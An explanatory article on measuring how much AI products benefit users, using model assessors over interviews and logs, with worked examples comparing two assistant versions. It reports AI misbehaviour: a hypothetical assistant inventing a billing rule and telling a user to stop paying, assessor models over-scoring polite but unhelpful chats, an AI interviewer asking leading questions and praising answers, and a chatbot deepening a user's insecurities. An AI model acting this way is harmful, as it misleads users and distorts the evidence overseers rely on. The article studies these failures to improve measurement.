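# Using AI to measure how people benefit, from interviews and interaction logs

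## What an AI assessor does and where error can enter

An AI assessor is a language model that reads evidence about a person's use of a product and estimates how much the product benefited them. The estimate may be a score from one to five, a number of hours saved, or a yes or no. Companies and researchers want such estimates for thousands of people, usually to learn whether a product is worth having or whether a new version is better than the old one.

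The evidence is either an interview or an interaction log. In an interview, a human or another language model asks a person what the product has done for them. An interaction log is the stored record of what a person and an AI system (or a support agent) said and did in a session. Interview answers are self-reports, which can cover what happened weeks after a session but depend on memory and candor. A log captures behavior as it happened but stops when the session does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it built its Anthropic Interviewer for roughly this reason. It had learned a great deal from earlier research about what people used Claude for, but far less about how Claude's outputs affected them.

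Automated estimates of satisfaction are older than today's language models. In *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, Park, Cha and Rhim (2018) trained a neural network on Samsung's customer service chats to predict which customers had left unhappy, improving on earlier programs that scored the emotional words in a chat. By 2023 researchers were using general-purpose language models to code text, which means sorting passages into categories and used to be done by hand. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes a system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that finds patterns across millions of conversations without human reviewers reading them. AI-led interviewing began with small trials and reached a large scale in 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews that Claude conducted in December 2025, in 70 languages, with people in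 159 countries.

### Why anyone wants one

The easiest way to learn whether a product helped is to ask for a rating, but most people never give one. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) counted 537 ratings among 8,880 support sessions at a consumer-goods firm, or about 6%. The figure was 16.2% at Samsung, and 3 or 4% for a chatbot that Zhao, Patterson and colleagues studied at Amazon in *From Metrics to Meaning*.

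People who leave ratings also differ from people who don't. Among Samsung's raters, 79.7% gave three stars or more, while the neural network inferred that only 45.5% of the customers who left no rating would have done so. Hong and Potteiger, who work for a company that sells this kind of analysis, had the language model GPT-4.1 score every session from one to five. Sessions that customers had rated averaged 3.62, and the rest averaged 2.91. Both gaps are model estimates, and nobody can check them directly because the other customers left no ratings to compare. The bias doesn't always run toward happy customers. More than four in five votes on the Amazon chatbot were thumbs-down, so a company can't correct its ratings by subtracting a standard amount.

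Usage figures exist for every user, but they don't measure how people benefit. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used it.

That leaves talking to people and reading what they wrote, and both are expensive. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies using conversational interviews have historically stayed small because they need skilled interviewers. With an AI interviewer, the same team could study 571 people. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized comparison with 41 students, in which a small AI model drew out about 65 percent more text per interview than trained non-experts did, in a similar time. More text isn't necessarily better evidence, and someone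 has to read it. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) takes as its ideal the measurement a researcher or domain expert would make by reading every document carefully, and starts from the fact that this is too expensive at scale.

### Version A and version B

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose AI assistant that people use to write letters, plan trips, fill in forms and ask for advice. It has built version B and wants to know whether B helps users more than the current version, A. For one month, it randomly assigns each user to A or B. It keeps the interaction logs of both groups and invites some users from each to an interview. An AI assessor then reads the logs and interviews and scores how much each user benefited.

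One of those users disputes an electricity bill with the assistant's help. If the dispute succeeds, she gets her money back and perhaps saves an afternoon of phone calls. Information about this change in her life reaches the company through several steps, each of which can introduce its own error. She says or does something that reflects the change, an interview or log records this in a transcript, the assessor scores the transcript, the company combines the scores into a total, and someone acts on the total.

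Error can start with users, who may misjudge what the assistant did for them. Anthropic searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for cases where the AI's influence on someone's beliefs, values or actions might have badly compromised their own judgment. Severe cases were rare. Depending on the kind of influence, they turned up between about once in 10,000 conversations and once in 1,000. But users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favorably, so an assessor that accurately reported their satisfaction would count some harm as benefit.

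The transcript may also not contain what the person would have said. When Wuttke and colleagues tested their voice interviewer, some people felt that it interrupted them while they were still thinking. The team changed the timing before the main study. Otherwise, the transcripts would have contained half-finished answers that no later reader could have told apart from short ones. Logs miss what happens after the user closes the window, such as a refund that arrives two weeks later.

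Errors can enter during scoring, when the AI misreads a conversation. Hong and Potteiger reviewed all 83 chat sessions in which GPT-4.1's score differed from the customer's own rating by two points or more. The model had scored 39 of them too high, and in 23 of those, the support assistant had been fluent and courteous throughout but had left the customer's task partly undone. One customer asked where to buy a particular bag of pet food and kept getting general guidance. The model predicted a rating of four, but the customer had given a one.

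Totals are unreliable when they leave some people out. In the same study, the model produced all five scores (overall satisfaction, agent, outcome, product and effort) for only 3,310 of the 8,880 sessions. It left a score blank when the transcript contained no evidence for it. That is better than guessing, but an average over the complete cases describes only the people who wrote enough to be scored on everything. If version B's users write shorter messages than version A's, the two totals will describe different sorts of people.

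Finally, a decision-maker can attribute a difference between totals to the new version when something else caused it. Zhao and colleagues compared Amazon's chatbot before and after an update. Satisfaction appeared to rise according to users' votes (an estimated effect of +0.164), but to fall according to a second estimate (−0.059), which predicted votes from a language model's scores of the answers. The two estimates therefore support opposite decisions about whether to keep the update. Zhao and colleagues lean toward the model because so few users vote. But they were comparing February with March, and the number of questions rose from 1,413 to 6,616 between those months, so the people asking, or what they asked about, may well have changed too. Random assignment protects the company with versions A and B from this mistake.

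Decisions based on a measurement also affect it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people or systems are rewarded for raising it.

### The vocabulary of measurement

A construct is the thing one wants to measure, such as time saved or improved wellbeing, as distinct from the score that stands for it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, stress that we can't observe most constructs directly. We have to infer them from things we can observe, and that inference always rests on assumptions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, split the work into stages. A broad idea ("B helps users more") has to become an explicit definition ("more users finish the task they came with"), then an instrument (a prompt and a scoring rule), and then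 measurements. Separating the stages lets people debate the definition without also debating the prompt.

Many ideas of benefit also depend on what would have happened to the same person without the product. The user with the electricity bill might have won her dispute anyway. Random assignment lets the company compare B with A, but not with having no assistant, because everyone in the experiment had one. Some assessors try to estimate this counterfactual. Anthropic (2026) describes work in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the time coding tasks actually took with Claude's guesses of how long they would have taken without AI.

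Validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the construct. The professional testing standards that Shepard (2016) quotes define validity relative to a proposed use, so a score can be valid for one use but not another. For example, a satisfaction score might be good enough for spotting angry customers but useless for showing that anyone saved time.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same score. An assessor that always gives courteous conversations a five is perfectly reliable but wrong. Reliability is easier to test than validity, because one can run the assessor twice and compare the scores. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), research on language models as judges has concentrated on reliability and left validity relatively unexplored. Yet researchers often skip even the reliability test.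 Hong and Potteiger, for example, did not rerun their prompt, and they make no claim about how stable their scores are.

Two kinds of error underlie the two properties. Random error scatters scores in both directions. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of measuring someone's height with a ruler, where each reading is the true height plus a small error. If the errors center on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Systematic error, or bias, pushes scores the same way each time, so a company that averages scores from a million logs can make its random error tiny without reducing its bias.

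Bias does least damage to a comparison when it is the same on both sides. If it simply adds a fixed amount to each score, then, with random error averaged away,

average score for B − average score for A = true difference + (bias under B − bias under A)

and equal biases cancel. Differential error is assessor error whose size or direction depends on who the person is or which version they used, and it does not cancel. Jacobs and Wallach's case is height as people report it on dating websites: men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. Anyone who used those figures to compare the sexes would find too large a gap, however many profiles they collected.

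### Sensitivity and specificity

When the assessor's verdict is a yes or no, two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of people who did benefit whom the assessor scores as having benefited. Specificity is the share of people who did not benefit whom it scores as not having benefited. Here are 100 invented users of version A:

| | Assessor: benefited | Assessor: did not benefit | Total |
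|---|---|---|---|
| Really benefited | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Really did not benefit | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 48 out of 60 (80%), and specificity is 28 out of 40 (70%). The assessor is wrong about 24 people, but its total of 60 is correct because the 12 people it missed and the 12 it wrongly counted offset each other by chance. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

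The assessor's errors happened to cancel out for version A, but they don't for version B. If B helps 80 users in 100 and the assessor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will find 64 of the 80 and wrongly add 6 of the other 20, for a total of 70. The measured gap between the versions is then 10 users, while the true gap is 20. With yes-or-no scores, equal error rates shrink the difference between versions rather than cancelling as a fixed bias does, though B still comes out ahead.

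Suppose instead that B is no more helpful than A but is more polite, and that its politeness misleads the assessor, as happened with GPT-4.1 in the support chats. The assessor's sensitivity stays at 80%, but its specificity for B drops to 50%. Of B's 100 users, 60 really benefit. The assessor finds 48 of them and wrongly adds 20 of the other 40, so it reports 68 for B, compared with 60 for A. The company sees an improvement of eight users in 100 when there is none. If B really helped only 50 users in 100, the assessor would still report 65, and the company would replace its assistant with a worse one.

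The company could not detect this from the assessor's output alone. It needs a calibration sample, a smaller set of cases from both versions with trusted labels, to estimate and correct the assessor's errors. Ludwig and colleagues show the risk of going without one. In applications to finance and political economy, changing only the labeling model and the wording of the prompt changed the size of the estimates, their statistical significance, and sometimes their sign.

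## Deciding what counts as a benefit

The company has to decide what counts as a benefit before anyone can label a calibration sample. "Benefit" has at least six plausible meanings, which differ in who can observe the benefit and how long they have to wait to see it.

| Candidate | Who can observe it | When | Can an interview show it? | Can a log show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the session | The user | As the session ends | Yes, if it follows soon | Partly, from ratings and remarks |
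| Task done | The user, or a third party such as the electricity company | Minutes to weeks later | Yes, once the result is in | Only if the task ends inside the session |
| Time or money saved | The user sees what she spent, but nobody sees what she would have spent | After the task | Only as her estimate | Only the time spent in the session |
| A new ability | The user, a teacher or a tester | Weeks or months later, with the assistant switched off | Examples, and her own opinion | Hardly, because the assistant is always present |
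| Improved wellbeing | The user, through questionnaires | Weeks later, given a reading from before | Roughly | Hints |
| Endorsement on later reflection | The user | Once she knows the consequences | Yes | Only if she comes back and mentions it |

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to collect data on, which is probably why so much of the evidence on AI assessors is about it. A pleasant experience has some value in itself, but companies mostly use satisfaction as a stand-in for the other five.

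Task completion is closer to what people came for. A log can show whether someone completed a task if the session contains the whole task, such as translating a paragraph. In the electricity dispute, the task was to get a refund, but the log contains only a letter.

Half the people in Anthropic's 81,000 interviews brought up time saved, more than mentioned any other benefit. Time is a poor measure on its own, because people can spend what they save on doing the job better. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a comparison across four tasks in which people with AI scored 25% more points than people without it, but showed no statistically significant difference in time taken. A researcher who had only timed them would have found no benefit. Saved time may also never reach the person as free time. A French freelance programmer told Anthropic's interviewer that the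 ratio of work to rest in his or her life hadn't changed at all. (Estimating minutes saved from logs has its own difficulties, which come later.)

"A new ability" can mean something a person can do with the assistant, or something they can still do without it. An American healthcare worker who had never worked on the back end of any software launched an app with Claude's help, which is a new ability in the first sense. A South Korean respondent got excellent grades by memorizing AI's answers, and felt guilty about it. Judged by grades alone, this respondent benefited, but only a test without the assistant would show whether they learned anything.

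Many people ultimately care about wellbeing, but so many other things affect it that a month with a slightly better assistant may not change it measurably. Reflection lets users take account of consequences they couldn't have known about during the session. Another South Korean respondent had confided in Claude while a friendship was under strain, and now called that "a stupid choice" because they had lost the friend as a result. They might well have given the conversation a good rating at the time.

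### A pleasing answer that turns out wrong

Suppose the assistant tells the woman with the electricity bill that her supplier must cancel any charge more than six months old. The assistant drafts a firm letter and says she can safely stop paying in the meantime. She is delighted, thanks it, and presses the thumbs-up button. The letter took her four minutes instead of an hour.

A week later the supplier replies that the rule doesn't cover her type of contract, and adds a late fee. She has no refund and spends an afternoon on the phone. An assessor reading the log would have recorded a satisfied customer, a finished letter and 56 minutes saved, whereas an interviewer calling after the supplier's reply would have recorded a failed task, lost time and money, and regret. Both would have read their evidence correctly, but they would have measured different things at different times.

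Real ratings show a similar reversal. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on Anthropic's search for conversations that risked compromising users' judgment, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to find that users liked such conversations. But Anthropic reports that approval fell below average when the text suggested that a user had already acted on a distorted value judgment or had sent a message drafted by Claude that wasn't true to them. Some users sent such messages to partners or relatives and then wrote things like "I should have listened to my intuition."

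The exception was users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them, who still rated their conversations favorably. So waiting helps when something contradicts the user, as the electricity company did, and helps much less when nothing does. For claims of fact, someone has to check the answer as well as ask the user about it. These results are also limited because people who press rating buttons are unusual and the researchers inferred from text alone that users had acted.

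### What would have happened anyway

Every candidate in the table describes something that happened. Calling it a benefit of the product also requires knowing what would have happened without the product. A log can't show this because it records only what did happen. People can guess in an interview, and they do so fluently, but they have no more access to what would have happened than anyone else.

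*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute that shows how far such guesses can mislead. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the advice group said they had followed the advice. These people said it had made them feel better, rating it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't followed it.

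The same one-point difference appeared among people who had talked about hobbies (0.98 points, against 1.00 in the advice group). Anyone who interviewed only the advice group would miss this and probably conclude that the advice worked. On a combined score from ten wellbeing and health questionnaires, the advice group was slightly worse off than the hobby group straight after the conversation, and no different at follow-up. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to begin with and might have felt better anyway, or they may report improvement because they think the researchers expect it. The trial can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because everyone in it talked to an AI.

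Anthropic's interviews had no comparison group. When asked whether AI had ever taken a step toward their vision of what it could do for them, 81% of people said yes. Their answers are informative about their experience, but someone who would have got just as far with a search engine could also truthfully say yes.

The company with versions A and B can avoid much of this difficulty by having the assessor score what happened to each user, then comparing the scores of the two randomly assigned groups. The assessor then doesn't have to estimate what would have happened under the other version. To compare the assistant with no assistant, the company could make some randomly chosen new customers wait a month for access.

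### Asking people about causes

Sometimes a comparison group is impossible, perhaps because everyone already has the product. International development charities have long had this problem, and their evaluators have developed two ways to interview people about what caused a change.

The Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP), set out in *Attributing Development Impact* (Copestake, Morsink and Remnant, 2019), starts from changes in people's lives and works back to their causes. A standard study has 24 individual interviews and four focus groups. The interviewers don't know which project they are evaluating, so they can't steer people toward it. They ask what has changed in a broad area of life, such as income or food, and then keep asking why. A separate analyst, who does know the project, sorts each causal statement by how it relates to the project.

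An interviewer studying an AI assistant might ask, "How has dealing with household paperwork changed over the past month, and why?" If a user answers that the assistant wrote a complaint that got her money back, the analyst codes the statement as explicit. If she says she now complains in writing and companies take her more seriously, the statement is implicit, because it fits the company's theory of how the assistant helps but she hasn't mentioned the assistant. If she says her supplier fixed its billing system, the cause is incidental. The analyst codes harms in the same way.

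Copestake and colleagues argue that such accounts need no control group because a comparison is already built into them. "I got the refund because of the letter" implies that without the letter there would have been no refund, but the speaker could be wrong about that. The hobby group in Luettgau's trial also gave credit to their conversations, though the researchers asked participants outright whether the advice had made them feel better. QuIP avoids such leading questions. Its open questions should reduce the temptation to please the interviewer, but they don't give the speaker a way to know what would have happened without the letter.

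QuIP has other limits, several of which its developers acknowledge. It generally doesn't estimate the size of an effect. Social Value UK (2021), a membership body for people who measure social impact, likewise describes it as a method for finding out what caused a change rather than how large the change was. Open questions bias answers toward recent events. An interviewer who doesn't know the project can't ask about its details. Hiding the project's identity from respondents is ethically contentious, though Copestake and colleagues compare it with blinding in clinical trials and recommend sharing the findings with people afterwards where possible.

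Rick Davies devised the Most Significant Change technique for a rural development program in Bangladesh that worked with more than 46,000 people and had no fixed list of outcomes to count. *The 'Most Significant Change' (MSC) Technique* (Davies and Dart, 2005) describes how staff ask participants or field workers to look back over a period, such as a month, name the most significant change in some part of people's lives, and explain why it mattered. Panels then read the stories, choose the most significant, record their reasons, and pass the chosen stories up to the next level of the organization. Someone may then visit the places concerned to check that these stories are true.

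The technique is good at finding changes that nobody had thought to measure, but bad at showing how common they are. Davies and Dart report that about 80 to 90% of the stories were positive in one program and about 90% in another, and that the technique favors people who tell a good story. They defend choosing exceptional cases as a way to learn what a program can do at its best, but advise against using the technique alone. TASO's *Most significant change*, guidance from a British center for evidence on higher education, adds that the technique is vulnerable to selection bias and to people's wish to give acceptable answers.

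The company could sensibly start by using Most Significant Change on a few dozen interviews, to check whether its list of candidate benefits is missing anything. It could then use QuIP to find out whether people mention the assistant without being prompted. Neither method would measure how many more people version B helped.

### What the support-chat studies measured

Two 2026 studies of customer support show how easily one candidate can be mistaken for another. In the first, Hong and Potteiger ran two kinds of test on GPT-4.1's five scores (overall, agent, outcome, product and effort). A convergent test shows whether a score rises and falls with another measure of the same construct, and a discriminant test shows whether it is distinct from measures of other constructs. Both use correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

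The overall score passed the convergent test reasonably well, correlating at 0.65 with the ratings customers gave in the chat. Excluding every session where the model and customer disagreed by two points or more raises the correlation to 0.91, but removing disagreements would improve almost any measure, and Hong and Potteiger don't present the higher figure as validation. They checked the component scores against a smaller survey, with 72 to 87 usable cases for each comparison. The outcome score correlated at 0.45 with customers' answers about whether their issue had been solved. The product score correlated at 0.06 with willingness to recommend the product, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hong and Potteiger attribute this to the survey question, since willingness to recommend also depends on price and habit. They may be right, but the product score correlated at 0.56 with customers'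 overall ratings, as one would expect if it largely measured overall satisfaction again.

The discriminant results support the same conclusion. The prompt told the model to judge the outcome regardless of how pleasant the agent was, and the agent regardless of the outcome. But the agent and outcome scores had a correlation of 0.84, and the outcome and overall scores 0.94. Combining all five scores predicted the customer's rating no better than the overall score alone. Some of this overlap is real, because a contact that goes well tends to go well in every respect, but some may come from a single model keeping its answers consistent. Hong and Potteiger still consider the component scores useful for explaining individual cases, such as the 4.8% of sessions in which a good agent was dealing with a bad product. The company with versions A and B can't assume that a score labeled "outcome" measures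 outcomes.

Whether the model was wrong can depend on what its score is meant to measure. In 29 of the 44 sessions that it scored far below the customer's rating, the problem was still unresolved when the chat ended, but the customer seemed to appreciate being heard or passed on to someone else. One customer reported a missing bag of pet food, got no fix in the chat, and gave a five where the model had predicted a two. The two was far off as a prediction of satisfaction, but it was arguably more accurate than the five as a judgment of whether the problem was solved by the end of the chat.

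This study also put unrated sessions at 2.91 and rated ones at 3.62. Hong and Potteiger sometimes give 2.91 as the figure for all customers, but if it is the average for unrated sessions, the average for all customers is nearer 2.95. They are confident about the direction of the gap but less so about its size, because the customers whose ratings they could check against were mostly happy.

Part of the gap could also arise if transcripts of unrated sessions contain less information and the model tends to choose 3, the middle of the scale, when it has little evidence. The average agent score was 4.00 in rated sessions and 3.42 in unrated ones, while the average effort score rose from 2.43 to 3.00. All three averages were closer to 3 in the unrated sessions, though less satisfied customers would produce the same pattern. The prompt allowed the model to leave a score blank, but nobody has tested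 how well it used that option.

Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, used GPT-5.4 to label 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform, mainly to compare two readings of each one: sentiment, meaning the tone of the customer's words, and a prediction of how satisfied the customer was. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations. Predicted satisfaction had a correlation of 0.47 with those ratings, against 0.36 for sentiment. When predicted satisfaction flagged a customer as unhappy, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 29% for sentiment. Potteiger also observed that a score of 3 often reflected insufficient evidence rather than mixed feelings.

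Tone and predicted satisfaction disagreed in 44% of conversations. In most of these, the customer sounded neutral or negative but the model predicted that they were satisfied. Politeness could also skew predicted satisfaction. When one customer stayed courteous while disputing a double charge, the model predicted a rating of four, but the customer gave a one and called the experience "a definite run around." Predicted satisfaction missed 69% of the customers who gave low ratings, about as many as sentiment did, though it raised fewer false alarms.

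The study tests whether a model can predict how customers rated the support they got, although Potteiger presents it as measuring whether they were helped. Those ratings measure satisfaction with the session, the first row of the table, and the evidence from risky Claude conversations shows how satisfaction can differ from help. A separate label for whether the customer had reported a problem is closer to a factual record. In the largest group, 43,704 conversations, customers had reported a problem and were still satisfied.

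The two studies are not independent. Potteiger wrote the first with Hong and the second alone, both under the Dimension Labs name, and the company's platform did the labeling in each. The company has an interest in showing that its kind of labeling beats surveys and sentiment scores. Both papers do report unflattering results, including the failed product test and the missed low ratings. But neither has an author from outside the company, and each study relies on one model and one client's customers.

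### A rubric for versions A and B

A rubric turns the chosen construct into instructions that an assessor can follow. The rubric below is for the company's experiment, and its examples come from the disputed bill. It measures whether users got their task done, because that is close to what they came for and they can report it within two weeks.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Construct | How far the user's task was finished, with a result that held up |
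| Task to score | The first task the user brought after joining the experiment |
| Comparison | Version B against version A, by random assignment. Do not estimate what would have happened otherwise |
| Time horizon | 14 days after the session |
| Evidence | An interview on day 14, plus any logs up to then |
| 1: Worse off | Acting on the answer caused a loss. *She stopped paying and now owes a late fee* |
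| 2: No progress | The task is where it started. *The supplier rejected the letter, at no extra cost to her* |
| 3: Partly done | A definite step is complete but the result is outstanding. *The supplier has agreed to investigate* |
| 4: Done after repair | The task is finished, but the user had to correct the assistant's work. *She got the refund after rewriting the letter* |
| 5: Done | The task is finished and she had nothing to correct. *The refund arrived* |
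| Not enough evidence | Nothing shows what happened after the session. Do not give a 3 instead. Thanks, politeness and a confident answer are not evidence |

The rubric specifies the first task because neither version can have influenced what the user asks for by then. If users chose the task themselves, many would pick their best story, as people do under Most Significant Change. A user whose refund would have arrived anyway still gets a five. Random assignment should put similar numbers of such users in both groups, so they don't favor either version.

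An assessor who has only the log will have to label many sessions "not enough evidence." The company should report the share of these sessions separately for A and B, and should not substitute satisfaction scores for the missing evidence. It can still record satisfaction as a separate measure.

The woman whose assistant invented a rule about old charges would have scored a five for satisfaction on the day of the session. Under this rubric, her log from that day gets "not enough evidence", and her interview two weeks later gets a one.

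## Interviewing people with an AI

The rubric for versions A and B relies on an interview two weeks after the session, and a company with thousands of users can't afford to have people conduct every interview. An AI interviewer is a language model that follows a researcher's plan and holds a typed or spoken conversation with one person at a time. A flaw in the plan affects every interview, so it doesn't average out as the quirks of many human interviewers partly would.

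### From research plan to transcript

Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude with special instructions, works in three stages: planning, interviewing and analysis. Researchers set the study's goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers edit it. Claude then interviews each participant for about 10 to 15 minutes. Finally, Claude and the researchers look for themes in the transcripts.

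In its first test of the tool, Anthropic (2025) put its hypotheses about each group of participants into the interviewer's instructions. Unlike QuIP's interviewers, who don't know the project, the model could then steer people toward what the researchers expect.

An interview guide contains main questions, which everyone gets, and follow-ups (or probes), which depend on what the person has just said. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform in which researchers write the main questions and a language model writes the follow-ups. Researchers can have the software ask the main questions word for word in a fixed order. The model also makes some yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the person has already answered the next question, is refusing to answer, or has had enough follow-ups. Researchers can first test the guide on simulated participants,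 which should catch questions that break the software but is a poor way to predict how real people will react to them.

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) gives a single model more freedom and controls it with written rules. The model should let people raise topics themselves, ask about specific events rather than generalizations, and find out why people hold their views. It should never suggest an answer, and it should ask only one question per message, though Geiecke and Jaravel found that models had trouble following this last rule.

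In the electricity dispute, "What has happened with the bill since then?" would be a good main question. If the woman mentions a late fee, "How did that come about?" is a good follow-up. "Did the letter help you get your refund?" breaks the rules because it suggests that she got a refund and that the letter helped.

People also have to consent, and the terms may affect what they are willing to say. For its December 2025 study, Anthropic told participants that it would use their answers for research and to improve its products, and store them for up to five years. If they had turned on Claude's memory feature, the interviewer might draw on their earlier conversations. For interviews after March 23, 2026, Anthropic may also combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and analyze repeat interviews with the same person together. These terms improve measurement by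 letting researchers compare what people say with what they do, but they also give people more reason to be guarded.

Researchers should keep the full transcript, including the interviewer's questions. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) reports on 66 spoken interviews in which a customized version of ChatGPT wrote a summary at the end and participants submitted only that summary, so nobody can check the summaries against what people said. Two summaries were about a different topic from the one recorded in the participant's questionnaire. Researchers should also note which model conducted each interview because, as Guven and colleagues point out, companies update their hosted models without announcement, so the model may change partway through a study.

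### The pilot

Anthropic piloted its interviewer on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists. It recruited them through crowdworker platforms, which are websites where people do small jobs. Afterwards, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at five or more out of seven, 96.96% gave a similar rating to how well the conversation had captured their thoughts, and 99.12% said they would recommend the format to others.

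Those ratings show that people don't mind talking to an AI interviewer, which matters if the company wants them to come back, but they are much weaker evidence that the interviews were good. In Gheyi and colleagues' study, 90.9% of participants rated the experience positively, but 28.8% complained of generic questions and 27.3% of insufficient depth. More leaned toward a human interviewer (37.9%) than an AI (19.7%).

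Anthropic also compared what people said in the pilot with how users interact with Claude. Of the people interviewed, 65% described AI's main role as helping them with tasks and 35% as doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's analysis of actual Claude conversations, the split was 47% to 49%. People may overestimate their own involvement, but the gap could also have other causes. The conversations came from different users, some of whom may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, and the interview figures are shares of people, while the log figures are shares of tasks. Measuring how much of the gap is misreporting would require interviewing people and reading the same people's logs.

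### What the interviewer asked 80,508 people

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic showed a pop-up invitation to people who had signed up for Claude at least two weeks earlier. The 80,508 people who took part talked about AI in general, including other companies' products.

Two participants have published their transcripts. One is the writer of the blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508*, and the other is austegard.com, in *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*. Both got the same main questions in the same order:

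1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI help you with?
3. Can you describe a time when working with AI felt like a step toward that?
4. How might AI develop in ways that go against your vision or values?
5. Is there anything else we should understand?

The follow-up questions differed between participants. The first wanted to direct AI like an orchestra conductor, and the interviewer asked why that role mattered. The second wanted a "co-brain" that would remember and connect ideas. When this person answered the fourth question by discussing memory technology, the interviewer pointed out that the question was about what could go wrong, and asked again.

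The interviewer also praised people often, calling one answer "beautifully articulated" and another "a powerful vision." Praise may keep people talking, but they also learn from it which answers win approval.

### What the 81% figure supports

The figure of 81% of people saying AI had taken a step toward their vision comes from Claude sorting their answers into categories, not from a box they ticked. Claude put 18.9% in "AI hasn't delivered," and the 81% is the total for the other categories, such as productivity and learning.

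Anthropic gives the question as "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" In both published transcripts, however, the interviewer asked "Can you tell me about a time", which assumes there was one. The interviewee in the austegard.com transcript had to dispute that assumption, replying "not in the way I'm asking for" before adding that Claude regularly helped with immediate problems. A classifier could reasonably count that answer as a yes or a no. The question is also easy to satisfy, since a single step at any time in the past is enough.

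The 81% figure comes from active users who, as Anthropic acknowledges, had already found enough value in Claude to keep using it. The invitation appeared inside the product, so people who had found Claude useless and left were unlikely to see it. Those who did see it had to volunteer 10 to 15 minutes. The large sample reduces the random error to about 0.3 percentage points either way, but it doesn't correct for the absence of people who left or declined.

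It may also matter that Claude conducted the interviews, inside its own product, for the company that makes it. In a separate Anthropic survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who distrust those companies have less reason to accept an interview with one. But those who did accept weren't especially deferential. A participant from Austegard.com told the interviewer that Claude's memory feature was "more of a hindrance than a help", and about 27% of all participants raised unreliability as a concern.

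The AI interviewer also asked people what they hoped for, then about a success, and only then about what might go wrong. It asked for a benefit that had already happened, but its question about harm was about how AI might develop. The writer of *anthropic research subject #80,508* answered the harm question with worries about tools that override their users. When asked whether they had already experienced anything like that, they said not explicitly. When the last question asked if there was anything else, they described a time when they were ill and stressed, and a chatbot had encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities until they were in a bad mental state for days. Without that question, the transcript would have contained a real benefit and mostly hypothetical harms.

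This casts some doubt on another of Anthropic's findings, that benefits tend to come from experience and harms tend to be speculative. Of those who mentioned learning as a benefit, 91% had experienced it, whereas only 46% of those worried about losing the ability to think had seen that happen. Some of that difference could come from the questions, which asked for an episode of benefit but a forecast of harm. The questions can't explain all of it, because 79% of those who said AI's unreliability led to bad decisions had seen it for themselves.

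Anthropic concedes that its sample and question order may have made people dwell on the positive and on tensions between hopes and fears. But it defends its finding that the same people tend to have both. For example, those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. The strength of this link ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times across pairs of hopes and fears, and Anthropic argues that it would be about the same for every pair if question order had produced the pattern. Those excited about emotional support also worried more about getting it than about being denied it, whereas one might expect enthusiasts to defend the use they were excited about.

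This is decent evidence against question order having the same effect on everyone. But the interviewer asked what would go against the vision that the person had just described, and some visions bring an obvious danger to mind. Someone who has just spent five minutes talking about AI companionship will easily think of dependence, while someone who wants to start a business may not think of other people losing their jobs. So question order could still make some links between visions and harms stronger than others. Anthropic could find out by asking a random half of participants about harms first.

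In any case, the reply concerns the link between hopes and fears, not the 81%. That figure is evidence that most active users who agreed to talk could describe some way AI had helped with something they wanted. The interviews are useful for listing the kinds of benefit people report, and Anthropic later used them for productivity ratings in *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). They don't show what share of people who try Claude benefit from it.

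### Comparisons with human interviewers

In a randomized experiment, Guven and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen varied only the interviewer, keeping the topic, interview guide and chat window the same. Twenty students typed to an AI and 21 to one of two trained but non-expert people. The AI asked 31 questions on average and the humans 14, mainly because it took about 3 seconds to produce a question and they took 39. By asking more questions, the AI drew out about 65% more text. Individual answers were shorter with the AI (112 characters against 150), but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

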